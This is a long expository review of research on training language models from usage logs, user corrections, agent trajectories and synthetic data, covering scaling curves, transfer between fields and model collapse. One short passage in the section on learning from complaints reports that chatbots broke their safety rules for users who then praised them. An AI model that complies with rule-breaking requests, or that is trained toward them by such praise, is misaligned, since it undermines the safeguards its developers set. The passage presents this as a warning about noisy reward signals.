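The researchers put little weight on standard coding tests, arguing that a company learns little about work on private projects from scores on isolated puzzles. That is a sensible choice for a product, but it means nobody can tell whether the training improved anything except code completion. They also suggest, though the experiment doesn't test this, that records of user corrections might eventually contribute more to a model's abilities than pre-training does.

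The method would be harder to apply to agents. Echo trains the model to produce the final code from what was visible at the start, which works when that code is a line or two that the context makes fairly predictable. In the membership-list session, the final code depends on a preference that the user revealed only at line 9. Training an agent to write that code immediately would teach it to guess the preference. Dong and colleagues leave agents to future work, and note that when a task lasts days, it is hard to tell which of the agent's suggestions contributed to the result.

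### Real and simulated records of programmers

If a model could write convincing logs, AI developers would not need users to produce them. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*. They paid 1,246 experienced programmers to record three days of work on their own projects. The recordings contain 4.63 million operations, such as edits, file views, terminal commands and requests to coding agents. They mainly show what people did themselves, so they are closer to the screen recordings that AI companies buy than to ordinary agent logs.

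For each recording, a language model wrote an imitation of the same length, using a description of the programmer's background. The imitations were much tidier than the recordings. In one real example, a programmer fixing a crash opened two irrelevant files, added a check, undid it, then added a different one and had to fix it after a test failed. The imitation shown beside it goes straight to the right file, makes the change, adds a test and runs it. Real programmers also alternated between rapid bursts of activity and pauses of tens of seconds, while the imitated operations were mostly about a second apart. The simulation therefore left out much of the trial and error that is also missing from published text.

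Li and colleagues then trained three small models to predict what a programmer was trying to do from the operations so far. All the tests used real recordings. A language model labelled the programmer's actual aim, and two experts corrected the labels. The table gives the share of predictions that a judging model rated as equivalent to the corrected label.

| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA3-8B |
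|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 2.24% | 1.84% |
| Simulated | 1.97% | 1.65% | 1.32% |
| Real | 5.84% | 4.93% | 3.76% |
| Simulated, then real | 7.63% | 6.52% | 5.21% |

Training on real data at least doubled every model's success rate, and training on simulated data alone slightly lowered it. The test had about 760 cases, so Qwen's drop amounts to only four predictions and could be chance, but the other two models also got worse. Simulated data seems to have been useful as preparation for real data. But the models trained on both had about twice as many examples, and no comparison model had the same amount of extra training on something else, so part of their advantage may have come from more practice with the format.

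The best of these models was right less than 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 13.6% without any special training. GPT-5.4 reached 6.6% from the recordings alone and 35.6% when it could search the programmer's project through an agent. For this task, looking up missing information helped more than fine-tuning a small model on thousands of recordings, though the models differ in size, so an exact comparison is impossible.

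Most of the useful information came from the programmers' own edits. When Li and colleagues removed these edits, Claude's success rate fell from 13.6% to 4.2%. Removing requests to coding agents reduced it by only 0.3 percentage points, partly because there were few such requests. This suggests that ordinary agent logs may be less useful, because the agent makes most of the edits and the human mainly writes requests.

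### Learning from complaints in conversation

Researchers without access to agent logs have used public collections of chatbot conversations to study whether complaints can improve a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took replies that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new ones. It was given only the original request in one version, and the old reply and the complaint as well in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind and repeated the experiment with a second collection, giving four comparisons.

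Including the complaint raised the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered the score in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Choosing conversations at random instead of looking for complaints would also have worked at least as well for WildBench.

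One possible explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests usually state clearly what the user wants, and training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Another problem is that the users were complaining about older, weaker models. If GPT-4o-mini would not have made the same mistake, the complaint could only distract it.

Praise is no safer as a reward. In one collection, many of the users who praised a reply were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would train the model to break those rules.

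Careful filtering can make the signal much more useful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that Liu and colleagues had also used. About 27% of the users' messages repeated a request with some feedback, while just over 1% expressed satisfaction. In Meta's method, the model rewrites its reply in response to the feedback, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

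Jin and colleagues tested the result by having a judging model choose, as the user would, between each new reply and ChatGPT's original. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons and the trained one 52%. A third model, which learned from rewrites made without seeing the user's feedback, won 46.3%. So 13.8 points of the 19.5-point gain came without user feedback, which added the other 5.7.

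Filtering mattered even more. A reward model removed poor examples, including rewrites that were worse than the original, and without this step the improvement on the user-based test was only about a tenth as large. The data contained more than the usual noise because Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from the model they were training but kept the users' messages, so many complaints must have referred to faults in replies that were no longer there.

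The researchers also tried to learn each user's preferences. A model wrote a short description of what each person liked, based on their earlier conversations, and training favoured replies that suited it. This clearly improved personalisation but had almost no effect on AlpacaEval, a standard test that isn't tailored to individual users. The resulting model won 77.9% of comparisons there, against 77.0% for a model trained with rewards that ignored who was asking.

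Jin and colleagues did find a gain in reasoning, but with simulated users. They knew of no public collection of conversations in which people worked through difficult reasoning problems with a model, so they simulated one. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and generated user messages that pointed out which step was wrong, without giving the right answer. They had the model rewrite the solutions, then trained it to prefer its rewrites. Its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of these tests covered science and general knowledge, so there was some transfer beyond the mathematics used in training.

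This is the most encouraging result for using corrections to improve reasoning. But the simulated users were unusually good at finding mistakes, because human annotators had already marked the faulty step in each solution. In ordinary conversations, users often ask for help because they can't find the mistake themselves. Jin and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on solutions rewritten without the hint. They had made a similar comparison for ordinary conversations and found that most of the gain did not require feedback. Some of the improvement in reasoning might likewise have come from extra training on mathematics.

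The newer methods of Wang and colleagues and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* work only if the model can make good use of a user's complaint. Liu and colleagues measured a similar ability by comparing chatbots' replies before and after the user objected. A reward model scored the second reply higher in 58% of cases for the weaker chatbots, not much better than chance, and in 74% for ChatGPT in 2023. Current models presumably do better, so old complaints would be more useful to them than to the models that received them.

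Wang and colleagues apply their method both to personal agents, which learn from their users, and to agents that work with terminals, screens and code. Much of the training signal for the second group comes from the environment. Even if training on that signal improves an agent's reasoning, a developer could get the same signal from a laboratory run without a user.

### Agent trajectories without users

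A laboratory run can teach a model more than how to use tools if the developer presents it in the right form. When an agent searches for an answer, the evidence is usually scattered across many tool results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the trajectory trains the model to imitate the agent's actions but not to predict the tool results. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACC* that the model therefore gets little practice at combining the evidence.

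The method turns each trajectory into a single long reading exercise. It collects the documents, files or tables that the agent consulted, adds some irrelevant ones, shuffles everything and asks the original question. The model must then answer without tools. In the membership-list session, this would mean giving the model the project's files all at once and asking for the correct edit.

Su and colleagues converted 10,802 trajectories into training data, from agents that searched the web, repaired software or queried databases. They generated the search questions from Wikipedia, and they do not say that any of the trajectories came from users' sessions. They kept only trajectories with a verified answer, and a stronger model supplied most of the reasoning that the trained model was meant to imitate.

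The trained model's score rose from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can keep track of similar items in a long conversation. Its score rose from 69.9 to 77.5 on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a large network. Both tests are relevant to agents that lose direction in long tasks. The changes were small on more general tests. The model gained 2.5 points on difficult science questions and 1.5 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It gained 3.3 points, or one question out of 30, on one year's questions from a mathematics competition, and did not improve on another year's.

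The format of the training data made a great difference. When Su and colleagues trained the model on the search trajectories in the ordinary way, its MRCR score fell to 42.2, lower than before the training. The same trajectories presented as reading exercises raised it to 58.3. On GraphWalks, both formats lowered the score, to 57.9 with ordinary training and 44.8 with the reading exercises. Only database trajectories improved the GraphWalks score on their own, probably because many of the database questions also involve following links from one record to another. That gain looks more like the result of practice on a similar task than a general improvement in reasoning, although combining all three kinds of trajectory worked best on both tests.

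It is unclear how well the method would work with usage logs. It needs a verified answer, and users often leave without confirming that the problem is solved. It also needs good reasoning to imitate. For software repairs, the stronger model solved only about one problem in ten from the collected files, so Su and colleagues had to show it the correct repair and ask it to write reasoning that led there. Such reasoning may be convincing even if nobody would find the answer that way, and it can't be produced like this for a real project that has no verified repair.

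### Better service or better reasoning

Cursor and Tencent tested their models on the same kind of work that had produced the training data, which is a good way to find out whether a product has improved. But users may accept more of a model's work because it has learned what they like, stopped making unwelcome suggestions or become able to solve harder problems, and only the last would narrow the reasoning gap.

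Cursor could separate these explanations fairly easily. It already tests every new version of Composer before release, though Jackson and colleagues describe this only as a check against serious declines. If the company published the scores from before and after a month of live training, others could see whether CursorBench scores improved along with users' reactions. Results on tasks that users rarely give Composer would be even more informative. Cursor would also need to train a second model on simulated sessions, the main alternative to real ones, using the same amount of computing power.

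OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the same comparison with far more data. They have millions of sessions on a wide range of subjects, and could train one model with these sessions and an otherwise identical one without them. No such comparison seems to be public. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed even the general recipe for the reinforcement learning behind Codex. The lack of published results is weak evidence either way, because a company would have commercial reasons to keep a large benefit secret and little reason to publish a disappointing result.

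## How reasoning improves as training examples are added

Few of the experiments on users' data varied the number of examples. Researchers have measured the effect of adding examples more carefully with worked solutions and laboratory trajectories, and their results give some idea of how many logs would be enough.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers add more of something, such as data. For data, a common form is

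L(D) = E + B / D^β

Here L is the average penalty for next-token prediction and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the penalty that no amount of data removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, B / D^β, is the reducible error, and the exponent β determines how quickly it falls as D grows.

Each time a developer halves the reducible error, it has to multiply its data by 2^(1/β). That means four times as much data if β is 0.5, about ten times as much if β is 0.3, and about a thousand times as much if β is 0.1. If β is 0.3, a company whose stock of usable sessions doubled every year would wait more than three years for each halving.

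The law applies to text similar to the training data, so it does not by itself predict scores on unfamiliar problems. In several of the experiments below, the score rises by roughly the same number of points each time the data grows tenfold, then flattens. If it flattens below the score a developer wants, no amount of data will be enough.

### A thousand worked solutions

Two experiments from early 2025 suggested that language models need very few training examples to reason better. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on AIME24, the thirty problems of a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition.

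In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. They kept 817 problems and chose solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks. Training a model on these solutions raised its AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions instead lowered its score to 6.5%.

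In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and had a Gemini model write the solutions. Training on these examples raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved out of thirty, while training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 36.7%. The model trained on the selected questions reached 56.7% when the researchers prevented it from ending its reasoning too soon and added the word "Wait".

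Both groups think the examples mainly brought out skills the model had learned in pre-training. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model of the same size, pre-trained on poorer mathematical data, and it reached only 10.0%. The *s1* data also support this view, because an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. A model could hardly learn much new mathematics from solutions that are wrong almost half the time, but it could learn to write long solutions and check them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a more extreme case in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from the thousand-example result that the ability was already in the weights.

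If this is right, these results don't refute Sutskever's complaint that models need too much practice, because the model had already done that practice in pre-training.

### Where more examples stopped helping

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested the published models with eight attempts per problem. *LIMO* held up fairly well, at 53.8%, but the original *s1* model scored only 35.8%. A later version of *s1*, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, scored 56.3%. The retest reversed one of the *LIMO* comparisons. Ye and colleagues had found that training on their 817 examples produced a higher score than training on a set of 114,000 called OpenThoughts, 57.1% to 50.2%. In the retest, the model that the OpenThoughts team had trained on the larger set scored higher, 64.2% to 53.8%.

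Sun and colleagues then sorted the thirty problems by difficulty and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on increasing numbers of R1's solutions. The table leaves out the four easiest problems. Its last two rows show public models from the OpenThoughts project, which used different data.

| Training examples | Medium (10 problems) | Hard (12 problems) | Extremely hard (4 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
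| 100 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% |
| About 114,000 | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0% |
| About 1 million | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% |

The results on the medium problems fit the idea that training brings out skills the model already has. The model went from failing most of these problems to solving nearly all after 500 to 1,000 examples, and it hardly mattered whether the examples covered algebra, geometry or logic puzzles. On the hard problems, the model improved more slowly and for longer. From 1,000 to a million examples, its score rose unevenly, by an average of 12 points with each tenfold increase.

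Much of the difficulty of the hard problems came from their length. Sun and colleagues split one into four steps. The *LIMO* model completed each of the first three in at least 87.5% of attempts but the fourth in 25%, so its chance of completing all four was about 19%. More examples seem to make each step more reliable, which would also help agents with long tasks.

The four hardest problems best match what people mean by the reasoning gap, because the usual methods work poorly on them. One asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones were. Counting the cases by number of blue corners is simple, but R1 kept trying a standard formula that makes the problem much harder. The fine-tuned models had also learned R1's strategies. When a language model compared their solutions to medium-difficulty problems with R1's, it rated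 about half as almost identical in strategy and the rest as mostly similar. Templates of the kind Ruthenis describes would also produce this similarity.

The column of zeros is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it appears. Sun and colleagues put a problem in the hardest group partly because existing models failed it, and the group has only four problems. A model that could run Python programs solved these problems in 25% of attempts, so the zeros show a limit of imitating R1's solutions rather than of language models in general.

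The number of attempts also matters when judging the claim that the model already had the skills. Before fine-tuning, the model solved a third of the thirty problems at least once in eight attempts. The *LIMO* model solved about 88%, close to R1's 90%. As with Composer 2, the training did more than make the model consistent. Pre-training may have supplied the mathematics, but the model rarely used it successfully until it learned to write longer solutions.

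### Seventy-eight agent sessions

*LIMI* makes a similar claim about agents, and its data look more like usage logs. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requests from the real work of developers and researchers and had GPT-5 write 18 more from changes to public software projects. Four doctoral students then worked with GPT-5 as the agent, retrying each of the 78 requests until the attempt succeeded. The sessions averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million.

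After training on these sessions, the open model GLM-4.5 improved from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of ten long tasks in programming and research. The same model reached only 47.8% when trained instead on 10,000 examples from another coding collection. Its score fell to 36.7% with 7,610 web-browsing examples and to 29.2% with 260 sessions from a third collection.

The collections differed in their tasks, format and source as well as their size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of examples. Xiao and colleagues recorded their sessions in the same command-line program used for the test, which probably helped the model. Their example query asks for a web version of the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks asks for the same thing in much the same stages. If that query was among the 78 training examples, the model was trained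 on a test task.

The improvement was much smaller on seven other scores for coding, science and customer service. Their average rose from 42.1% to 45.6% with the command-line program. The paper's larger figure of 57.2% also counts AgencyBench. Without the program, the average of the seven rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. The 78 sessions seem to have taught the model to handle long tasks in a particular program, with little effect on its general reasoning. Still, the results show that a few sessions with skilled users can improve a model more at a given kind of work than thousands from other sources.

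### Scaling to a million examples

In the *OpenThoughts* project, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of data far more systematically. They ran more than a thousand experiments, most of which trained a model with seven billion weights on 31,600 examples. They used the results to build a set of 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. Training on this set raised the model's average on twelve tests from 24.0% to 55.3%. On a mathematics competition that they had kept out of the experiments, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.7%. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

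In their experiments, scores rose as the number of training examples grew from 316 to 31,600, and better choices of data raised scores at every size. The source of the questions mattered most. The best and worst sources of code questions differed by 17 points in average score, even though the same model wrote all the answers. The choice of that model, called the teacher, also mattered. Answers from QwQ-32B made better training data than answers from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

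Removing wrong answers, however, brought no significant improvement. This fits the *s1* result but conflicts with *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), which argues that a trajectory is no more useful for training than its weakest step. That paper studies software agents, and a model trained on their trajectories learns to imitate pointless or mistaken intermediate actions even if the final code works. The two claims could both be true, because a wrong answer to a mathematics question may still contain pages of useful reasoning. Usage logs are more like the software agents' trajectories than the mathematics answers.

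*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the work to agents. They generated up to 100,000 trajectories and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, which raised its average score on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. They also compared two ways of expanding the set from 31,600 trajectories to 100,000. When they only collected more attempts at the same tasks, the score on a set of software repairs rose by 3 points and the score on terminal tasks fell by 2, both within the margin of error. When they also had a model reword some of the tasks, the scores rose by 7.7 and 5.0 points.

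The new wordings added no new problems, because a model had produced them by rewriting 997 questions about the cryptocurrency platform Tezos in more than 21,000 ways. The method also gave more attempts to tasks that seemed harder, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the experiment shows that 100,000 trajectories are not too many, provided they don't all start from the same requests. Raoof and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the trend continues into the millions.

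*SWE-Master* (2026) gives another curve, for software repair alone. The share of problems that the agent solved rose from 6.2% without fine-tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 examples, and the agent needed fewer steps. The paper describes the gains as logarithmic and suggests that they approach saturation after 48,000 examples. However, 60,000 is only 25% more than 48,000, so a logarithmic curve would look almost flat over that range even if it kept rising.

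### Using the same data more than once

A developer who runs out of new examples can train on the old ones again. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. Repeating the text more often and enlarging the model eventually led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training text more closely but predicts new text worse.

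They delayed this with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by continually pulling the weights towards zero. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. With both measures, they matched the result their baseline would have reached with 5.17 times as much text. At an exponent of 0.3, that much extra text would lower the reducible error by about 39%.

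*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improves on this by adjusting how many examples the model processes before each update and by dividing the text differently on each pass. However, the best settings can require so many sequential updates that training would take impractically long. The results also come from only one type of network and one heavily filtered collection of web text.

These methods are most useful for small amounts of valuable data. By the earlier rough estimate, users write about 1.3 billion tokens in a million average sessions, only a few times as much as Kim and colleagues used. A company could therefore get more from its users' corrections by training on them repeatedly. Kim and colleagues also report in their abstract that their methods made mathematical text 17.5 times as effective as it was in ordinary continued pre-training. If such gains carry over to larger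 models, they weaken the case for collecting more logs, because a better training method could replace several years of growth in usage.

### Training in one field and testing in another

The *OpenThoughts* experiments on question sources also show how far training in one field carries over to others. The first row of the table gives the average of the untrained model's separate test scores. Each other row is for a model trained on 31,600 examples, with questions from a single source and answers generated by R1.

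| Training questions | Code tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 46.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming puzzles | 25.3% | 50.9% | 40.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 12.4% | 58.8% | 45.6% |
| Physics questions | 11.9% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

Programming puzzles raised the science score by 11 points, and mathematics problems raised it even more than physics questions did. The models may have learned R1's habit of working at length and checking its work, which is useful in many fields. But training on mathematics or physics made the models worse at code. The puzzles require the shortest possible program or a clever trick, so they resemble routine software work less than the word "code" suggests.

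Raoof and colleagues held back several agent tests until they had finished choosing their training data. The training tasks came from software repair, questions about using computers and the Tezos questions, but the model still improved from 6.8% to 47.8% on work with medical records and from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial analysis. Before training, the model was a poor agent, so much of this improvement may come from learning to use a terminal and persist with a task. On a code-editing test where it already scored 28.9%, it gained only 3.5 points.

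Training on a narrower range of data transferred less to other tasks. Another team had fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on 18,000 examples of coding work. In the comparison by Raoof and colleagues, this training raised the model's score on software repair from 13.2% to 37.6% and more than doubled its score on calling tools correctly. But its score fell from 2.2% to 0.7% on terminal tasks and from 11.7% to 3.7% on code editing, and stayed at 1.3% on financial analysis. This is probably the best available evidence of the risk of training only on logs of routine coding.

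Researchers disagree about how well fine-tuning carries over to new problems. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuned models did well on familiar problems but failed on new ones or new combinations. The survey of fine-tuning cites a study in which models combined simple skills to solve more complex problems they had not seen, and suggests that failures may reflect poor training conditions rather than a limit of fine-tuning.

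### Number, variety and difficulty in usage logs

More examples usually improve reasoning, but the gains shrink as more are added. Logs would have a clear advantage if only the number of examples mattered, but even then, a company that had gone from 100,000 sessions to a million would need ten million to repeat the gain.

Some kinds of variety help more than others. For reasoning questions, Guha and colleagues got the best results with one or two good sources, and using sixteen sources of code questions lowered the average score by 5 points. For agents, Raoof and colleagues found that four sources gave more balanced results than one, but sixteen did worse than four. Adding weak sources just for variety evidently hurts performance. In *s1*, training on a thousand questions chosen only for variety left the AIME24 score at 26.7%, the same as before training.

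Logs may be more useful than their routine subjects suggest, at least for making agents more reliable at common work. Even when thousands of users ask for the same kind of web page, they word their requests differently and work on different projects. Rewording alone seems to have helped, although adding more attempts at one task stopped helping after 31,600 trajectories.

The difficulty of the training examples has the most consistent effect. When Ye and colleagues trained models on 500 easy problems or 500 hard ones, the model trained on the hard set scored 16 points higher on AIME24. The hard problems came from earlier years of the same competition, but that model also did best on a different mathematics test. Guha and colleagues gained 4 to 6 points over random selection by choosing questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length. For agents, Raoof and colleagues gained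 about 3 points by choosing the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5, although choosing those that drew the shortest also beat random selection by about 2 points.

A developer who wanted only difficult sessions would have to discard most of a typical log collection. *LIMO* kept 817 problems out of at least ten million. At that rate, a million sessions would supply about 80. The developer could accept many more, but would still have to find sessions in which the agent struggled and then succeeded. Failed sessions contain no solution to imitate. In the public logs, agents rarely noticed and corrected their mistakes.

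## Synthetic data as a substitute for human examples

A developer who can't find enough difficult sessions in usage logs can have a model invent them. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports on five leading models consistently describe synthetic data, not real-world data, as the core of reinforcement learning for agents. If invented examples are good enough, reasoning could improve just as fast without any growth in agent use, because companies could use computing power to generate the missing examples.

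Developers make such data in three main ways. The simplest is to have a model rewrite human text, such as by turning a web page into a clearer article or a list of questions and answers, ideally without changing the facts. This adds little new knowledge but can make existing knowledge easier to learn.

Another way to make synthetic data is to have a strong model solve problems and keep the solutions that pass a check. The quality of the check matters more as the problems get harder. Suppose a check accepts every right solution and 5% of the wrong ones. If the strong model is right in 20% of its attempts, one in six of the accepted solutions is wrong. If it is right in only 2%, about 71% are wrong. Guha and colleagues found that wrong answers did little harm in training on mathematics and code, but this may not hold when a developer wants to teach a model new methods.

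The third way is to build an artificial environment with its own tools, data and tasks, and often a second model that simulates the user. This method comes closest to replacing usage logs because it produces whole trajectories.

### From a template to a kept trajectory

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pipeline that starts with only a category of task. One task it produced was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The steps below follow that example, but the figures for the two attempts in step 5 are invented.

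1. An agent with a terminal and a search tool receives the category "planning a travel itinerary". It collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions from the internet and stores it in a database.
2. The agent writes tools for using the database. In the trip example, one tool lists every hotel in a city and another submits the finished plan.
3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solving program may reach the data only through the tools, which guarantees that a model with the same tools can solve the task. If the check rejects the solution, the agent corrects one of the programs.
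4. The agent makes the task harder and updates both programs. The final request forbids repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan together, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Cheaper hotels come with looser rules.
5. The model in training attempts the task. It picks a hotel at 900 yuan, meals at 160 and 170 yuan, restaurants rated 4.2 and 3.9, and an attraction at 100 yuan. The check rejects this plan because of the second restaurant. In another attempt the model chooses one rated 4.1 instead, and the plan passes.
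6. DeepSeek keeps the task if at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. The successful attempt earns a reward in reinforcement learning. A developer could also keep its trajectory as an example for fine-tuning.

The task is hard to solve but easy to check. A city with 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 20 attractions has 348,000 possible plans for a single day, but the checking program examines only the one submitted.

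The filter in step 6 removes broken tasks, but it also removes many that are just very hard. If the model solves a task in 1% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that it will solve the task at least once in 100 attempts and the task will be kept. If it solves the task in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is about 10%. Training on the remaining tasks therefore mostly makes the model more reliable at tasks it can already solve occasionally.

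The Hangzhou request also states every condition at the start, which real users seldom do. A simulated user could withhold the budget until the agent has proposed a plan. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model plays the user in a separate session. Its instructions cast it as the assistant, and it receives the agent's replies as user messages. The model never sees the agent's reasoning or tool calls, so it can judge the agent only by those replies.

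### Model collapse

Researchers have warned since at least 2023 that models trained on other models' output may get worse. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) credit Shumailov and colleagues with formalising this idea as model collapse. Part of the cause is chance, because a random sample of a model's output is most likely to miss rare cases.

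Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 is about a rare kind of problem. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.1% chance of being about that problem. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that none of them will be, in which case a model trained only on the new documents can't produce examples of the problem for the next model. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, the probability that the problem has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A kind of problem that appeared in half of the original documents would almost certainly still be present.

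This would be a serious flaw in data meant to close the reasoning gap, because the rare cases are the ones models already handle badly.

The rare document doesn't disappear if the developer keeps the original collection and adds each round's output to it. After ten rounds, the collection has grown to 11,000 documents, and on average one in 1,000 is still of the rare kind. This calculation doesn't include the mistakes that models introduce as they write, which also build up unless someone filters them out.

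Some researchers doubted that this precaution would be enough. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues in which synthetic text caused collapse even when it made up as little as 1% of the training data. That experiment used a small version of GPT-2 and simple stories. To test this at a more realistic scale, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, each with up to three billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens.

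### Rewritten text in pre-training

Kang and colleagues found that the effect of synthetic text depended on its kind. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rewritten web pages and two thirds ordinary web text needed a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same prediction error as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone gave no speedup. The best share of rewritten text they found was about 30%.

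Textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from outlines or keywords did worse than rewritten text. Training on them alone led to clearly higher error than training on web text, much as the theory of model collapse predicts. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. Rewriting probably works better because each page keeps the content a person put there, including the rare cases.

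The five- to tenfold speed-up probably overstates the value of new examples, because the comparison text was unfiltered and rewriting also cleaned it. The advantage of synthetic text seemed to shrink as models grew. Kang and colleagues trained each model on synthetic text for only one round, so their results can't rule out the slow loss of rare cases over ten rounds.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared more methods in *BeyondWeb* (2025). In its smaller experiments, it trained models with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens, usually half real and half synthetic. The scores are averages over 14 tests, mostly of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

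| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| Real text and a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| 20 billion tokens of real text, used once | 46.2% |
| Good web text and summaries of it | 46.7% |
| Good web text and rewritten poor web text | 48.6% |
| Good web text and rewritten versions of it | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's own mixture of rewriting methods | 50.4% |

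A model trained on DatologyAI's mixture scored higher than one trained on twice as much real text, so the supply of web pages does not set a fixed limit on a model's score. But the rewriting model was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have passed on some of that knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for the continuations, and rewriting could have it to a lesser degree.

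In larger runs, DatologyAI trained a model with eight billion weights on text that was 40% synthetic. It needed 23 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, a speed-up of 7.7 times. The speed-up was 2.7 times against Nemotron-Synth, a competing collection made by rewriting good pages. The smaller figure is a fairer measure of DatologyAI's method because both collections used selected sources.

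The rewriting model does not have to be strong. Kang and colleagues got better results when they increased the rewriter from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, but no further gain at 70 billion. DatologyAI saw little improvement beyond 3 billion. This suggests that the gains from rewriting don't come mainly from the rewriter's knowledge, since a larger rewriter should otherwise have helped more.

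A developer with a small amount of valuable text can also avoid some of the drawbacks of repeating it by rewording it. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text and testing it on short factual questions. The model scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten reworded versions. A company could reword its users' corrections in the same way. However, neither this test nor the ones above measured whether a model could solve unfamiliar problems.

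### Agents trained on invented tasks

For agents, developers combine invented material with real material in varying proportions. DeepSeek lists four groups of tasks for the reinforcement learning of V3.2.

| Work | Tasks | Environment | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
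| General tasks, such as the trip | 4,417 | Invented | Written by models |

Only about 5% of these tasks, set in 1,827 environments, were entirely invented, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a test of what they contributed. On a sample of 50 invented tasks, the model that had helped to create them succeeded in 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 in 62%, so they were not trivial. DeepSeek then trained a fine-tuned version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on the invented tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use whose tools and environments it had not seen in that training. A related model, trained only on search and code, did not improve on these tests.

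This is evidence that skills learned in invented environments transfer to others, and it suggests that the variety of tools matters more than the amount of practice. But it doesn't show that invented users can replace real ones. One of the three tests, Tau2-Bench, gives agents customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with a model playing the customer. DeepSeek used its own model for this role. An agent that had only learned to deal with customers played by models could therefore do well on this test.

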